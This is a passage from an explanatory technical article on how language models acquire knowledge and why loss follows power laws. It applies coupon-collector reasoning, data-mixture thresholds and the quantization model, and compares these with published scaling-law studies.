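The rows exaggerate the difference between the two collectors, because the careless one risks losing each coupon at every draw and the clumsy one only at about every thousandth draw. A careless loss rate of 1 in 10,000 per draw gives roughly a 10% risk of losing a coupon between two of its appearances. It is therefore fairer to compare it with a clumsy loss rate of 1 in 10, which makes the long-run shares of coupons held almost equal, at 91% and 90%. In both cases the collector keeps most of the coupons but will almost never hold them all at once.

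A network is more like the careless collector, since experiments show facts fading while the network trains on other text. But a constant q does not fit the speed of fading well. If q were constant, knowledge would take about 22 times as long to fall to 10% of its original level as to fall to 90%. With a decline of 25% per tenfold increase in time, which Chang and colleagues measured in some conditions, it would take about 1,600 times as long. Either a mixture of fragile and durable facts or gradual fading of each fact could explain the difference.

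Under unequal weights, forgetting affects rare concepts most. The network holds concept k for a fraction p_k/(p_k + q) of the time, so a concept whose weight equals q is missing half the time, however long training lasts. This limit resembles Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold but is gradual. In the Zipf version of the birthplace task with α = 0.4, a q of 0.0001 would keep the excess loss from falling below about 9% of its starting value. Without forgetting, the excess loss passes that level after about 4,200 draws and continues to fall.

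### What prior knowledge changes

Many of these counts come from small networks trained from scratch and may not apply to pretrained models, which can often learn something new from very few examples. *Nothing from Something* (2026) provides some support for this. It compared a GPT-2-sized model pretrained on ordinary text with an untrained one, varying the number of training examples containing the number zero from 1 to 1,024. Both models improved rapidly, but the untrained one consistently needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues likewise found that new people became easier to learn as training progressed.

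Chang and colleagues, however, found that OLMo gained no more from an exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion, even when they used the same learning rate for both. The 7-billion-parameter model did gain more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one. According to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), children learn words faster as they learn more of them, but language models do not.

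These findings are compatible if prior training removes the delay that all facts share but does little to reduce the number of exposures needed to store an arbitrary detail. Even the earliest OLMo checkpoint had processed 170 billion tokens and had probably already formed its recall mechanisms. A model may also be able to infer part of how zero behaves from what it has learned about other numbers, but it cannot infer Anna's birthplace from other facts. Recent large models still appear to benefit from repetition. In tests of five models from 2025 and 2026, *KoAGE* (2026) found that knowledge of new Korean words rose by 5.5 percentage points per logarithmic unit of mentions in a text collection, an imperfect proxy for exposures.

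A small number of examples can also mean many exposures. Fine-tuning on one sentence for 30 passes exposes the network to the same fact 30 times, all in the same words. Training settings that produce a larger gain from each exposure may not help in the long run. Chang and colleagues' smaller batches produced larger gains per exposure, but those gains faded sooner.

To settle how much prior knowledge lowers m, researchers would have to train early and late checkpoints of one model on the same invented facts, at the same learning rate. They would vary the number of exposures from one to several hundred and change the wording each time. They would then measure the share of questions in unseen wording that the model answers correctly, both immediately and after training on billions more tokens.

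If one exposure is enough, the late checkpoint should answer nearly all the questions after a single insertion. If prior knowledge lowers m, the late checkpoint's whole curve should shift towards fewer exposures. The delayed test would show whether that advantage lasts or the model learns the facts sooner but then loses them.

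## Do training examples behave like independent draws?

The coupon-collector formulas assume that each training example is drawn independently. Real training sets are finite, contain duplicates, and consist of documents that each mostly cover one subject. Some of these differences slow coverage and others speed it up. The table shows average coverage in the birthplace task, with 1,000 equally common people.

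| Arrangement of the data | After 1,000 examples | After 5,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 63.2% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |
| Ten sentences per person, shuffled | 65.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 independent sentences, read repeatedly | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Ten copies of each of those sentences, shuffled | 47.9% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Runs of five sentences about one person | 18.1% | 63.2% | 86.5% |
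| Ten sentences per person, sorted by person | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Five random people in every example | 99.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

### Shuffling, repetition and order

Training programs usually shuffle a fixed dataset and work through it, so no example returns until the next pass. If the dataset consists of independent draws, shuffling changes nothing, and the first pass follows the coupon-collector curve. The first pass differs from that curve only when the dataset is more balanced than chance would make it. If each person has ten sentences, the probability that a given person has not appeared after a fraction x of the pass is about (1 − x)^10, compared with e^(−10x) for independent draws. The two probabilities are close at first, but halfway through the pass they are 0.1% and 0.7%. Half of all runs on the balanced dataset have seen everyone within about 5,200 draws, compared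 with 7,270 for independent draws.

Further passes over the same data add exposures but no coverage. Ten passes over 1,000 sentences contain as many examples as 10,000 fresh draws, yet 37% of the people never appear. In practice, the number of passes often differs between parts of the data, and a single value of n cannot then describe the training run. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) points out that when developers mix a scarce source, such as text in a minority language, with abundant web text, only the scarce source repeats.

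Copies scattered through a dataset have much the same effect as extra passes. They make little difference early in training, when the network has seen few copies of the same sentence, but by the end it has in effect read a smaller dataset several times. If some documents have far more copies than others, duplication also changes the concept weights.

From the start, copies or related sentences that arrive together reduce the number of independent draws. If each run of b sentences concerns one randomly chosen person, n sentences contain n/b independent draws, and coverage is about 1 − e^(−n/(bK)). With runs of five, halving the loss takes 3,466 sentences instead of 693, and seeing everyone takes about 37,400 instead of 7,485. If run lengths vary but don't depend on the person, b is the average length.

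The n/b rule assumes that the network learns a concept from one exposure. If it needs ten, repetition can help. Ten passes over 1,000 sentences would teach 63% of the facts, while 10,000 fresh draws would teach 54%, because many people would have appeared fewer than ten times. Runs of ten sentences would teach 39% of the facts after 5,000 sentences, compared with 3% for independent draws, but after 20,000 sentences the runs would teach less, 86% compared with 99.5%. These figures treat ten exposures in a row, or in identical words, as equal to ten varied and well-spaced ones, which the experiments with inserted facts make doubtful.

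Putting the examples in a deliberate order changes how coverage grows during a pass, but not the coverage at the end. For example, sorting the sentences by person makes coverage rise in a straight line. But if the network forgets, the order also affects what it retains at the end.

### When one document shows several concepts

If each document names c different people chosen at random from K, a given person is absent from one document with probability 1 − c/K and from all n documents with probability about e^(−cn/K). So n documents are about as likely to include that person as cn single draws. Part of this gain comes from counting documents rather than words. If a document about five people is five times as long as a document about one, new people appear no faster per word.

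The time needed to see everyone is harder to analyse because it depends on which concepts appear together. In *Speed and concentration of the covering time for structured coupon collectors*, Falgas-Ravry, Larsson and Markström study draws that can each show any set of items. When every draw shows c random items, and c is small compared with K, the number of draws needed to see all K items, divided by (K ln K)/c, approaches 1 as K grows. For 1,000 people and ten per document, the average is about 745 documents.

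Natural documents seldom mix their subjects at random. Suppose instead that the 1,000 people belong to 100 families of ten, and that each document covers one whole family. Average coverage after any number of documents is the same as before, because each person still appears in one document out of 100. But seeing everyone now requires only 100 different families, which takes 519 documents on average instead of 745. Coverage also varies more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 31 people after 100 documents, compared with 10 for random sets.

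Falgas-Ravry and colleagues prove a general limit on this saving. If the concepts have equal weights, and each document shows μ concepts on average and never more than M, the finishing time is at least roughly (K/μ)(ln K − ln M). The families reach this limit. When ln M is negligible compared with ln K, the limit is close to (K ln K)/μ, and the finishing time is predictable however the concepts co-occur.

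A few enormous documents can destroy this predictability. Suppose that one document in 1,000 is a directory of all 1,000 people and every other document names one person. The average document then names about two people, which suggests a finishing time of about 3,700 documents. In fact the collection is almost always complete when the first directory arrives, after 1,000 documents on average. A tenth of runs finish within 105 documents and another tenth take more than 2,300. (Falgas-Ravry and colleagues call this a coupon collector with a lottery.)

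No individual run in this example follows the average learning curve. After 1,000 documents, 13.5% of the excess loss remains on average. About 37% remains in the 37% of runs where the directory has not arrived, and none remains in the others.

One very rare concept has a similar effect on the finishing time. If Anna appears in one sentence out of 100,000 and everyone else is common, the time to see everyone is the wait for Anna, which varies greatly between runs. The finishing time becomes predictable again when many concepts are about as rare as the rarest. A long but finite Zipf list meets this condition, so completing it takes a very long but fairly predictable time.

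### Question answering and document counts

Researchers can count how often a fact appears in a web corpus, even though they don't control it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several training corpora for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. They tested language models on the questions without giving them access to the documents. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000.

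Accuracy would rise much faster if each relevant document gave the model the same independent chance of learning the fact. A chance of about 3% would produce 25% accuracy after ten documents and 94% after 100. The slower observed rise probably reflects both differences between facts and errors in counting relevant documents. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The count also doesn't distinguish copies from independent statements of the fact.

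A correlation of this kind cannot show that frequency causes the difference, because rare facts may also be harder to learn. They may involve unfamiliar names or appear in fewer different wordings. Kandpal and colleagues found that people answered the rare questions more accurately than the common ones. This rules out the explanation that the rare questions are harder to understand, but the people had the relevant text in front of them, so their results do not show how hard the facts are to memorise.

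In a second, stronger check, the researchers chose questions at every level of frequency, removed all their relevant documents from a corpus called C4, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents and little on the rest, where it was already poor, so the documents evidently mattered. However, the removal took out about 30% of the corpus and shortened training by the same proportion, and the researchers describe no comparison model that lost an equal number of random documents. The experiment also cut the number of relevant documents for each chosen question to zero, so it does not show how much accuracy a tenfold increase would add.

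*LMEnt* (2025) followed the same kind of count during training, comparing how often a fact appeared in each interval of 20,000 steps with whether the model learned or forgot it. Models learned 8% of the facts that appeared one to ten times in an interval, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. The share of facts learned was highest in the last interval, even though the learning rate was lowest then. Frequency therefore affects how likely a model is to learn a fact, but does not determine whether it will. A literature review by Shah and Kathrotia, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that failures on rare knowledge persist despite scaling and remain poorly characterised.

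### Images, captions and pairs of objects

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in models that connect images with text. The researchers estimated how often 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, appeared in five training sets and tested 34 models, including versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Performance on a concept rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests, and appeared in models trained only on synthetic images and captions.

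These plots compare common and rare concepts in finished models, so they are not learning curves. Each point also averages over many concepts, so individual concepts could still have sharp thresholds even though the average rises gradually.

The researchers' own test of rare concepts clearly shows differences in difficulty. Models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on 290 of the least frequent concepts than on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. But the rare concepts include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are probably harder to tell from their relatives than most everyday objects.

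A training example can also fail to provide the exposure it appears to contain. In the same study, the researchers found no concept shared by the image and the caption in 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. The same concepts also tend to be rare across datasets. Concept frequencies in four of the datasets had pairwise correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, and Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 for document counts in five text corpora. Adding another web corpus is therefore much like taking more draws with the same unequal weights.

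Images usually contain several objects, which raises the question of whether each object counts as a separate draw. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on images and captions whose objects had never all appeared together in training. The geometric mean of the objects' training frequencies, which is 10,000 for two objects that occur 1,000 and 100,000 times, predicted how well CLIP matched images with captions. When finding images from captions, CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. The researchers infer that CLIP learns the objects separately even though they do not occur independently.

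*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It measures how much more often two concepts occur together than their separate frequencies would predict, and finds that accuracy differs greatly between pairs with high and low values. The two results may be compatible. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search as successful if the right match was among the top ten, which a model could often achieve by recognising only some of the objects. Their new combinations could also contain familiar pairs, because only the complete set had to be new. Counting c objects as c draws is thus reasonable for recognising each object, but it probably overstates what a model learns about objects that usually appear together.

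### A threshold in the data mixture

Even if the draws are independent, what a network learns from one source can depend on the rest of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained networks of different sizes on biographies of invented people mixed with educational web pages, and varied the biographies' share of the text. A network with 410 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 1.28 million people, learned almost nothing about them when the biographies made up 30% of the text or less. At 40%, it answered 80% of the test prompts correctly. The transition also appears in the loss, so pass-or-fail scoring does not explain it.

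Independent collecting could produce the jump on its own. Gu and colleagues' figures imply that each biography appeared about 75 times at the 30% share and 100 times at 40%. If every fact needed about 90 exposures, the network would learn few facts at 30% and most at 40%. But longer training should then make up for a smaller share, and it did not. When the researchers trained the same network four times as long with a 20% share, each biography appeared about 200 times, yet accuracy stayed near zero. A network with 70 million parameters had still learned almost nothing about a smaller population after some 3,000 exposures to each biography.

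In an independent collecting model, halving a source's share doubles the training needed. The smaller network followed this rule only for shares above about 40%. Below that, the training needed grew much faster as the share fell. At a 25% share, reaching 40% accuracy took more than 2.9 times the steps predicted by a power law fitted to the larger shares.

Steady forgetting does not explain the results either. Suppose a network loses each fact at a constant rate and relearns it when it reappears. If it retains 80% of the facts when they make up 40% of the text, it should still retain 67% when they make up 20%.

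### How competition for capacity produces the threshold

Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a network has limited storage and uses it where it reduces the total loss most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the most valuable items. Let r be the share of the text that comes from the fact source, and p the probability that an example from that source requires a given fact. The argument then has four steps:

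1. One bit of storage spent on a fact lowers the average loss by r × p. Since the facts are equally common, the last one is worth as much as the first.
2. A bit spent on web text becomes less valuable as the network stores more, because the most useful patterns come first. If the excess loss on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), the value of another bit is proportional to (1 − r) × M^(−(1 + α)).
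3. The best use of a small network is therefore to store only web patterns. Facts become worthwhile once the value of another web pattern drops below r × p.
4. From that point, all further capacity goes to the facts until the network has stored every one.

The transition can be very narrow. If the facts would fill 5% of a network's capacity and first become worth storing at a 30% share, then with Gu and colleagues' fitted α of 0.283, an ideal learner would store all of them once the share reached about 31.4%. The measured transitions are wider, as one would expect because gradient descent trains networks imperfectly.

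Longer training does not help below the threshold, because more exposures do not change the relative value of the facts. An independent collector has no such limit, because it learns each concept only from that concept's own exposures, and learning from web pages takes no space from the biographies.

The explanation fits the quantization model well, although that model was not designed for mixtures. In that model, a network learns concepts in order of usefulness until it runs out of capacity. Adding a source with a million equally common facts inserts a million concepts at almost the same place in the ranking, so the network learns nearly all of them together or none. Training on biographies alone produces no threshold, because the network has nothing more useful to store.

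The theory also predicts that a fact's frequency in the whole mixture must exceed a threshold proportional to M^(−(1 + α)), where M is the network's size, so larger networks can learn rarer facts. To test this, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies widely different frequencies and recorded the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. Doubling the network's size therefore lowered the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2, rather than the predicted 2.4. This is better evidence for competition than the jumps are, because the prediction came from a separate measurement.

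The researchers found a similar relationship in three families of published models, using Wikipedia page visits as a stand-in for how often facts appear in the training data. This evidence is correlational, and popular subjects may differ from obscure ones in more than frequency.

If facts fall just below the threshold, discarding some of them can increase the number learned. The network with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of its training data. When Gu and colleagues kept a random 56% of the biographies without raising their total share of the data, each remaining one appeared more often, and accuracy on the full set rose to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was almost zero. In another experiment, with real Wikipedia biographies, adding short summaries made the facts about three times as frequent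 and multiplied the number learned by 20.

Such abrupt changes are less likely to be visible in an ordinary mixture. Gu and colleagues note that a source such as Wikipedia contains material of varying difficulty, so pieces of knowledge may have different thresholds, and average accuracy could rise smoothly as the source's share grows.

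## Which account predicts measured learning curves?

If a network needs a fixed number of exposures to learn each concept, its learning curve should be S-shaped when all concepts are equally frequent and follow a power law when their frequencies follow Zipf's law. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025) tested this prediction in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*. They trained networks on an artificial language and varied only how often each rule occurred.

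### One grammar, two sets of frequencies

Each input starts as a class label. A rule replaces the label with s symbols, and further rules replace each of those with s more. After L rounds, the resulting symbols form the input, and the network must predict the label. There are V symbols at each level and R possible rules for each symbol. In one set of experiments, L and s were both 2, and V and R were both 25, giving 390,625 possible inputs of four symbols each.

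Pairs of symbols that come from the same hidden symbol occur with the various labels in the same proportions. A network can use these correlations to group the pairs and recover the rules, but random variation hides them in a small training set. When all rules are equally common, the correlations become detectable at about the same point, after roughly V × R^L examples, and the error drops in an S-shaped curve. Here that point is 15,625 examples, or 4% of the possible inputs, so the network cannot be relying on memorised inputs.

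The researchers then gave the rules at one level Zipf frequencies. In their theory, a rule with frequency f_k takes about V × R^(L−1)/f_k examples to learn, and the network can classify an input only if it has learned every rule at that level that the input uses. For large training sets, the error is then about

s^(L−1) × (n/(V × R^(L−1)))^(−α/(1+α)).

The exponent is the same as Hutter's, although his learner was a lookup table and this network generalises. The depth of the hierarchy affects only how much data the network needs before the power law begins. With α = 1, the network needs about 1,000 examples to learn each symbol's most common rule, about 16,000 for the fourth most common, and about 630,000 for the rarest. At 16,000 examples, the error falls steeply if the rules are equally frequent, but a network trained on Zipf frequencies should still be wrong on more than a fifth of inputs.

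The measured curves closely followed these predictions for several values of α and R. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they combine neighbouring symbols layer by layer. Moving the Zipf frequencies to a different level of the hierarchy made little difference.

The quantization model assumes a fixed exposure threshold without explaining it. The formula also suggests that such a threshold can come from the amount of data needed to separate a weak correlation from noise. Multiplying the number of examples by a rule's frequency gives about R^(L−1) exposures at each input position, whether the rule is common or rare. Each additional level of hierarchy multiplies this threshold by R. In this experiment the threshold is about 25, but the theory leaves out constant factors, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

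### Why next-token prediction keeps its exponent

The same change in frequencies had a different effect when the task was predicting the next token, as language models do, rather than classifying whole texts. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers to predict the last symbol of each input from the earlier ones. The learning curve followed a power law even with equal frequencies, and switching to Zipf frequencies did not change its exponent.

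With little data, a network can use only the last few symbols. More data reveals the weaker correlations with symbols further back, which lets the network reconstruct another level of the hierarchy. Each level takes about R² times as much data as the one before and divides the excess loss by V^(s−1)/R. Together these give a power law with exponent

β = ln(V^(s−1)/R) / (2 ln R).

The paper prints this formula with the sign reversed, which would make the loss rise with more data. The transformer experiments used V = 32, R = 8 and s = 2. Learning each new level should therefore take 64 times as much data and cut the excess loss to a quarter of its previous value, so β is 1/3.

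Zipf frequencies make some rules at each level easier to learn and others harder. But each level still takes R² times as much data as the one before and removes the same share of the excess loss, so the slope across many levels stays the same. Only the final loss and the finer details of the curve change. The measured curves agreed with this for frequencies ranging from equal to the extreme where each symbol always uses the same rule. In that extreme case the bottom level has no rare rules, so rare rules cannot be the cause of the power law.

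Hutter's mechanism did appear in a simpler experiment with a one-level grammar. With no hidden structure to reconstruct, the network had to memorise which symbols followed which, and its excess loss fell with exponent α/(1 + α).

The result for deeper grammars depends on each symbol having a limited number of rules. With eight rules and α = 1, learning the rarest rule takes 64 times as much data as learning the most common, about the same increase as moving up one level, so rare rules cause only a limited delay. If the number of rules were unlimited, as in Hutter's theory, errors on rare rules could eventually shrink more slowly than errors from missing context. New names and facts keep appearing in natural text, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a tail of rare concepts governs the learning curve of language models.

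### Do published exponents fit the quantization model?

According to the quantization model, if excess loss falls as a power law in network size with exponent α, it should fall as a power law in the amount of training data with exponent α/(1 + α). The table compares this prediction with published fits to language models, starting with the 2020 fit by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI.

| Fit | Exponent for size | Predicted exponent for data | Measured exponent for data | Status |
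|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 | Historical |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 | Historical; later revised |
| Reanalysis of Chinchilla | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 | Replaces the 2022 fit |
| Pythia, 2023 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.037 to 0.06 (training steps) | Small models |

The Kaplan and Chinchilla studies differ on how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes much of the discrepancy to the fact that the Kaplan study used small networks and did not count embedding parameters, which represent individual tokens. Kaplan's formula has no term for irreducible loss, the part that no amount of data or parameters can remove. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that this omission can make a fitted exponent less than half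 its proper value.

Small exponents are also a poor test of the relation. With a size exponent of 0.076, the quantization model predicts a data exponent only 0.005 lower. With a size exponent of 0.34, the gap is 0.09, so Chinchilla is a better test. The original Chinchilla exponents are close to the prediction, but the reanalysis contradicts it by finding a larger exponent for data than for size, when the quantization model always predicts a smaller one.

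The Pythia exponents for training steps are lower than predicted, but they come from checkpoints within single training runs. The learning rate was still high at many of those checkpoints, and the choice of optimiser can change this exponent even on the same data. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from a wider range of studies, including image and speech studies, and judged the results too messy to support or contradict their model.

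### Looking for quanta in Pythia

Examining individual predictions is a more direct test. Michaud and colleagues did this with Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes, all trained on about 300 billion tokens of text. They recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, on about 10 million test tokens. The average loss of the six smallest models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest model did not fit the trend, and they left it out of the estimate.

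In the earlier parity experiment, the loss on each subtask dropped sharply once. In Pythia, the loss on some tokens also fell abruptly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on several quanta, each of which lowers the loss a little. This explanation may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. Even the sharp drops are uncertain, since there was only one model of each size and a drop could be a quirk of one training run. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

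The losses also did not separate into learned and unlearned tokens. A loss close to zero was the most common result, and larger models achieved it on more tokens. But most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits. A theory of the overall curve therefore has to explain how networks improve on tokens they still predict badly.

To find quanta automatically, the researchers grouped tokens by their gradients, assuming that two predictions use the same internal mechanism if training on them would change the parameters in similar ways. They applied the method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. Many of the clusters made sense, such as one containing predictions that continued a numbered sequence.

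If these clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the Zipf distribution implied by the learning curve. The curve's exponent for network size, α = 0.083, implies that a cluster's size is proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.08. The measured power was about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the prediction within the uncertainty, but it leaves α anywhere between about 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the excess loss would take about five times as many parameters if α were 0.44, and more than 30 million times as many if it were 0.04.

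The method also gave the wrong slope on the parity task, about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4, and the error was larger than the stated uncertainty. It may also have sampled the wrong part of the distribution, because it used tokens that the smallest model already predicts well. These tokens contribute little to the average loss and exclude any quantum that only larger models learn.

Michaud and colleagues also evaluated 143 checkpoints from each of the four smallest models. The share of tokens with almost no loss grew during training, much as it did with model size. Because they measured only losses, these results cannot show whether a quantum appears once and then persists inside the network. A stronger test would identify components in the finished network, trace each one back through the checkpoints, and compare when it first appears with how often the text requires it. The test would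 have to measure components separately from the loss, because the quiet features that Naidu and colleagues found in algorithmic tasks formed before the loss fell.

### A joint law for network size and data

The quantization model is more successful at predicting how network size and data work together. The original paper treated them as separate limits, but a 2026 article by Eric Michaud combines them in one formula. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compares this formula with three alternatives. Its experiments used five network sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and four amounts of distinct text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. The researchers tuned the number of passes through the text and other training settings for each of the 20 combinations.

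The standard Chinchilla formula predicts the loss as

E + A/N^a + B/U^b,

where E is the irreducible loss, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of distinct tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. Size and data have separate terms, so increasing the text from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every network. In the experiments, larger networks gained more from the extra text. A small network presumably has no room for much of what additional text could teach it.

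The formula from the quantization model captures this interaction:

E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α.

The expression in brackets shrinks as the network learns more quanta. If parameters are scarce, the first term dominates and adding data helps little; the reverse holds if data are scarce. The researchers also propose an extension, SoftQ, whose extra parameter, ρ, controls how sharply learning switches from one limit to the other. The other alternative, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, adjusts the Chinchilla formula for the diminishing value of repeated text.

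The table shows the typical error of each formula (the root mean squared error in the predicted loss). For the middle column, the researchers fitted the formulas to the results for 100 to 300 million tokens, then used them to predict the results for 400 million.

| Formula | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 results | Error on 400 million tokens | Error on another group's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
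| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quantization model | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quantization formula has roughly half the error of the Chinchilla formula, even on results it was not fitted to, and uses one fewer constant. This is good evidence that network size and data jointly limit learning, at least for small networks trained repeatedly on the same text.

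The good fit is weaker evidence for quanta, because Kaplan and colleagues proposed a formula of the same shape in 2020 without assuming them. They chose how to combine model size and data based on the formula's mathematical behaviour when data are plentiful. Setting ρ to 1 + α in SoftQ gives their formula, except that it adds an irreducible loss and imposes the quantization model's relation between the two exponents. Both the quantization formula and SoftQ assume that relation, so their good fit tests it less directly than fitting the two exponents separately would.

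The exponent is also poorly determined because the data cover such a narrow range. For an unlimited network, the fitted SoftQ curve is 0.306 + 2.249 × U^(−0.125), with U in billions of tokens. The loss falls from 3.31 at 100 million tokens to 2.83 at 400 million, still far above the supposed limit of 0.306. If we assume an irreducible loss of 1.5 instead, a power law through the same two endpoints has an exponent of about 0.22, nearly twice as large. Yet the two curves differ by only 0.008 at 200 million tokens, which is no more than SoftQ's typical error.

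### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* makes the strongest case for doing without a list of concepts. It predicts the data exponent from two properties of a text that researchers can measure without identifying its concepts.

The first property is how much the preceding tokens help predict the next one. The *conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty about the next token that remains for the best possible predictor given the d tokens before it. It falls as d grows, and the theory assumes that the gap to its limit shrinks as d^(−γ). The second property is the correlation between tokens d places apart, which the theory assumes falls as d^(−κ), where κ is the exponent that the paper calls β.

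The prediction follows in three steps, where n is the number of training tokens:

1. A correlation estimated from n tokens has random error of about n^(−1/2). A network can detect the correlation at distance d only if d^(−κ) is larger than this error.
2. The longest useful distance therefore grows as n^(1/(2κ)).
3. If the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss depends on the uncertainty that remains, which falls as d^(−γ). Substituting the distance from the second step gives

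data exponent = γ/(2κ).

On this account, more data lets the network use more of the preceding text. The idea comes from the hierarchical grammar, but the formula no longer requires a grammar or a list of rules.

The researchers tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of each.

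| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from conditional entropy | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| κ, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | about 42 times as much | about 140 times as much |
| Points on the measured curve consistent with the prediction | first 10 of 12 | all 8 |

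The last row shows how much of the learning curve the researchers could fit before the fitted exponent no longer agreed with the prediction, allowing for the uncertainty in both. They expected the fit to fail with very large training sets, once the useful distance approached the network's maximum context.

The agreement on WikiText is fairly loose. Within the stated uncertainty, halving the excess loss could take about 65 to 390 times as much data. The correlations in WikiText also do not follow a single power law. They decay at one rate over short distances and another over longer ones. The researchers used the short-distance rate because their networks could not yet use the longer-distance correlations.

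A second test is more demanding than comparing exponents, because a theory is much less likely to match a whole family of curves by chance than a single slope. The theory predicts that a network's loss on tokens with d preceding tokens follows the same curve for every d, once the amount of training data is divided by d^(2κ) and the loss by d^(−γ). For both collections of text, the measured curves nearly coincided after this rescaling. Changing γ or κ much beyond their estimated ranges generally made the match worse, although a lower κ improved it for one type of transformer.

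The prediction has no free parameters in the sense that nobody adjusted γ or κ to fit the learning curve. But the estimate of γ depends partly on the networks. There are too many possible contexts to count, so the researchers estimated the conditional entropy from the losses of their best-trained models. Different architectures gave consistent values, which makes it more likely that γ is a property of the text.

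Researchers have tested the theory only at a modest scale, where useful context spans a few tens of tokens. The theory also explains little about how networks learn individual facts. A network could learn birthplaces one at a time while its average loss depended mainly on how much context it could use, so the learning curve would show almost nothing about how it learned them.

### Power laws from data without power laws

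All the accounts of power laws in language so far start from a regularity that is itself a power law, such as Zipf weights or slowly fading correlations. Barkeshli and colleagues asked whether this is necessary. They built a random network of 8,192 points, averaging about 13 neighbours each, and generated sequences by repeatedly moving to a random neighbour. They trained a small transformer to predict the next point. All the points occur about equally often, and correlations fade exponentially with distance, so the data contain no power law.

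The excess loss followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for data and 0.75 for network size. An exponential curve fitted much worse, with a mean squared error about 24 times larger for data and about seven times larger for network size.

To predict the next point, a learner has to estimate the probability of each possible move. If it does this by counting, its excess loss falls in proportion to 1/n, as for any average of noisy observations, which explains the data exponent of about 1. Collecting theories usually assume that each concept has a fixed answer, which a learner either knows or does not. Here, a learner that has already seen a move many times can still improve its estimate of how likely the move is.

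The quantization model cannot reproduce this result. In that model, a size exponent of 0.75 implies a data exponent of 0.43, and no value of α gives a data exponent of 1 or more. But an exponent near 1 is much larger than those of language models, so the experiment leaves open whether the slow improvement seen in language requires some power law in the text.

To get closer to natural language, the researchers trained networks on text generated by increasingly simplified language models. In the simplest model, each token depended only on the one before it. The exponent for network size changed steadily as they simplified the text, but the exponent for data stayed near 0.5, about the same as for real web pages.

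This result is a problem for the idea that more data helps mainly by extending the useful context. Each token in the simplified text depended only on the previous one, so looking further back could not improve predictions, yet the loss kept falling with a similar exponent. Rare word pairs could be responsible, because the frequencies of word pairs were still very unequal. The result is therefore compatible with a collecting account, although nobody has shown that collecting caused it.

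The exponent of 0.5 is also much larger than the 0.14 to 0.19 found for TinyStories and WikiText. Part of the difference may come from how the two studies treat irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues fit it as a separate constant, while the rescaling in *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* works only if irreducible loss is negligible. The studies also used different text and training methods, so their exponents are not directly comparable.

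### Smooth surfaces and separate clusters

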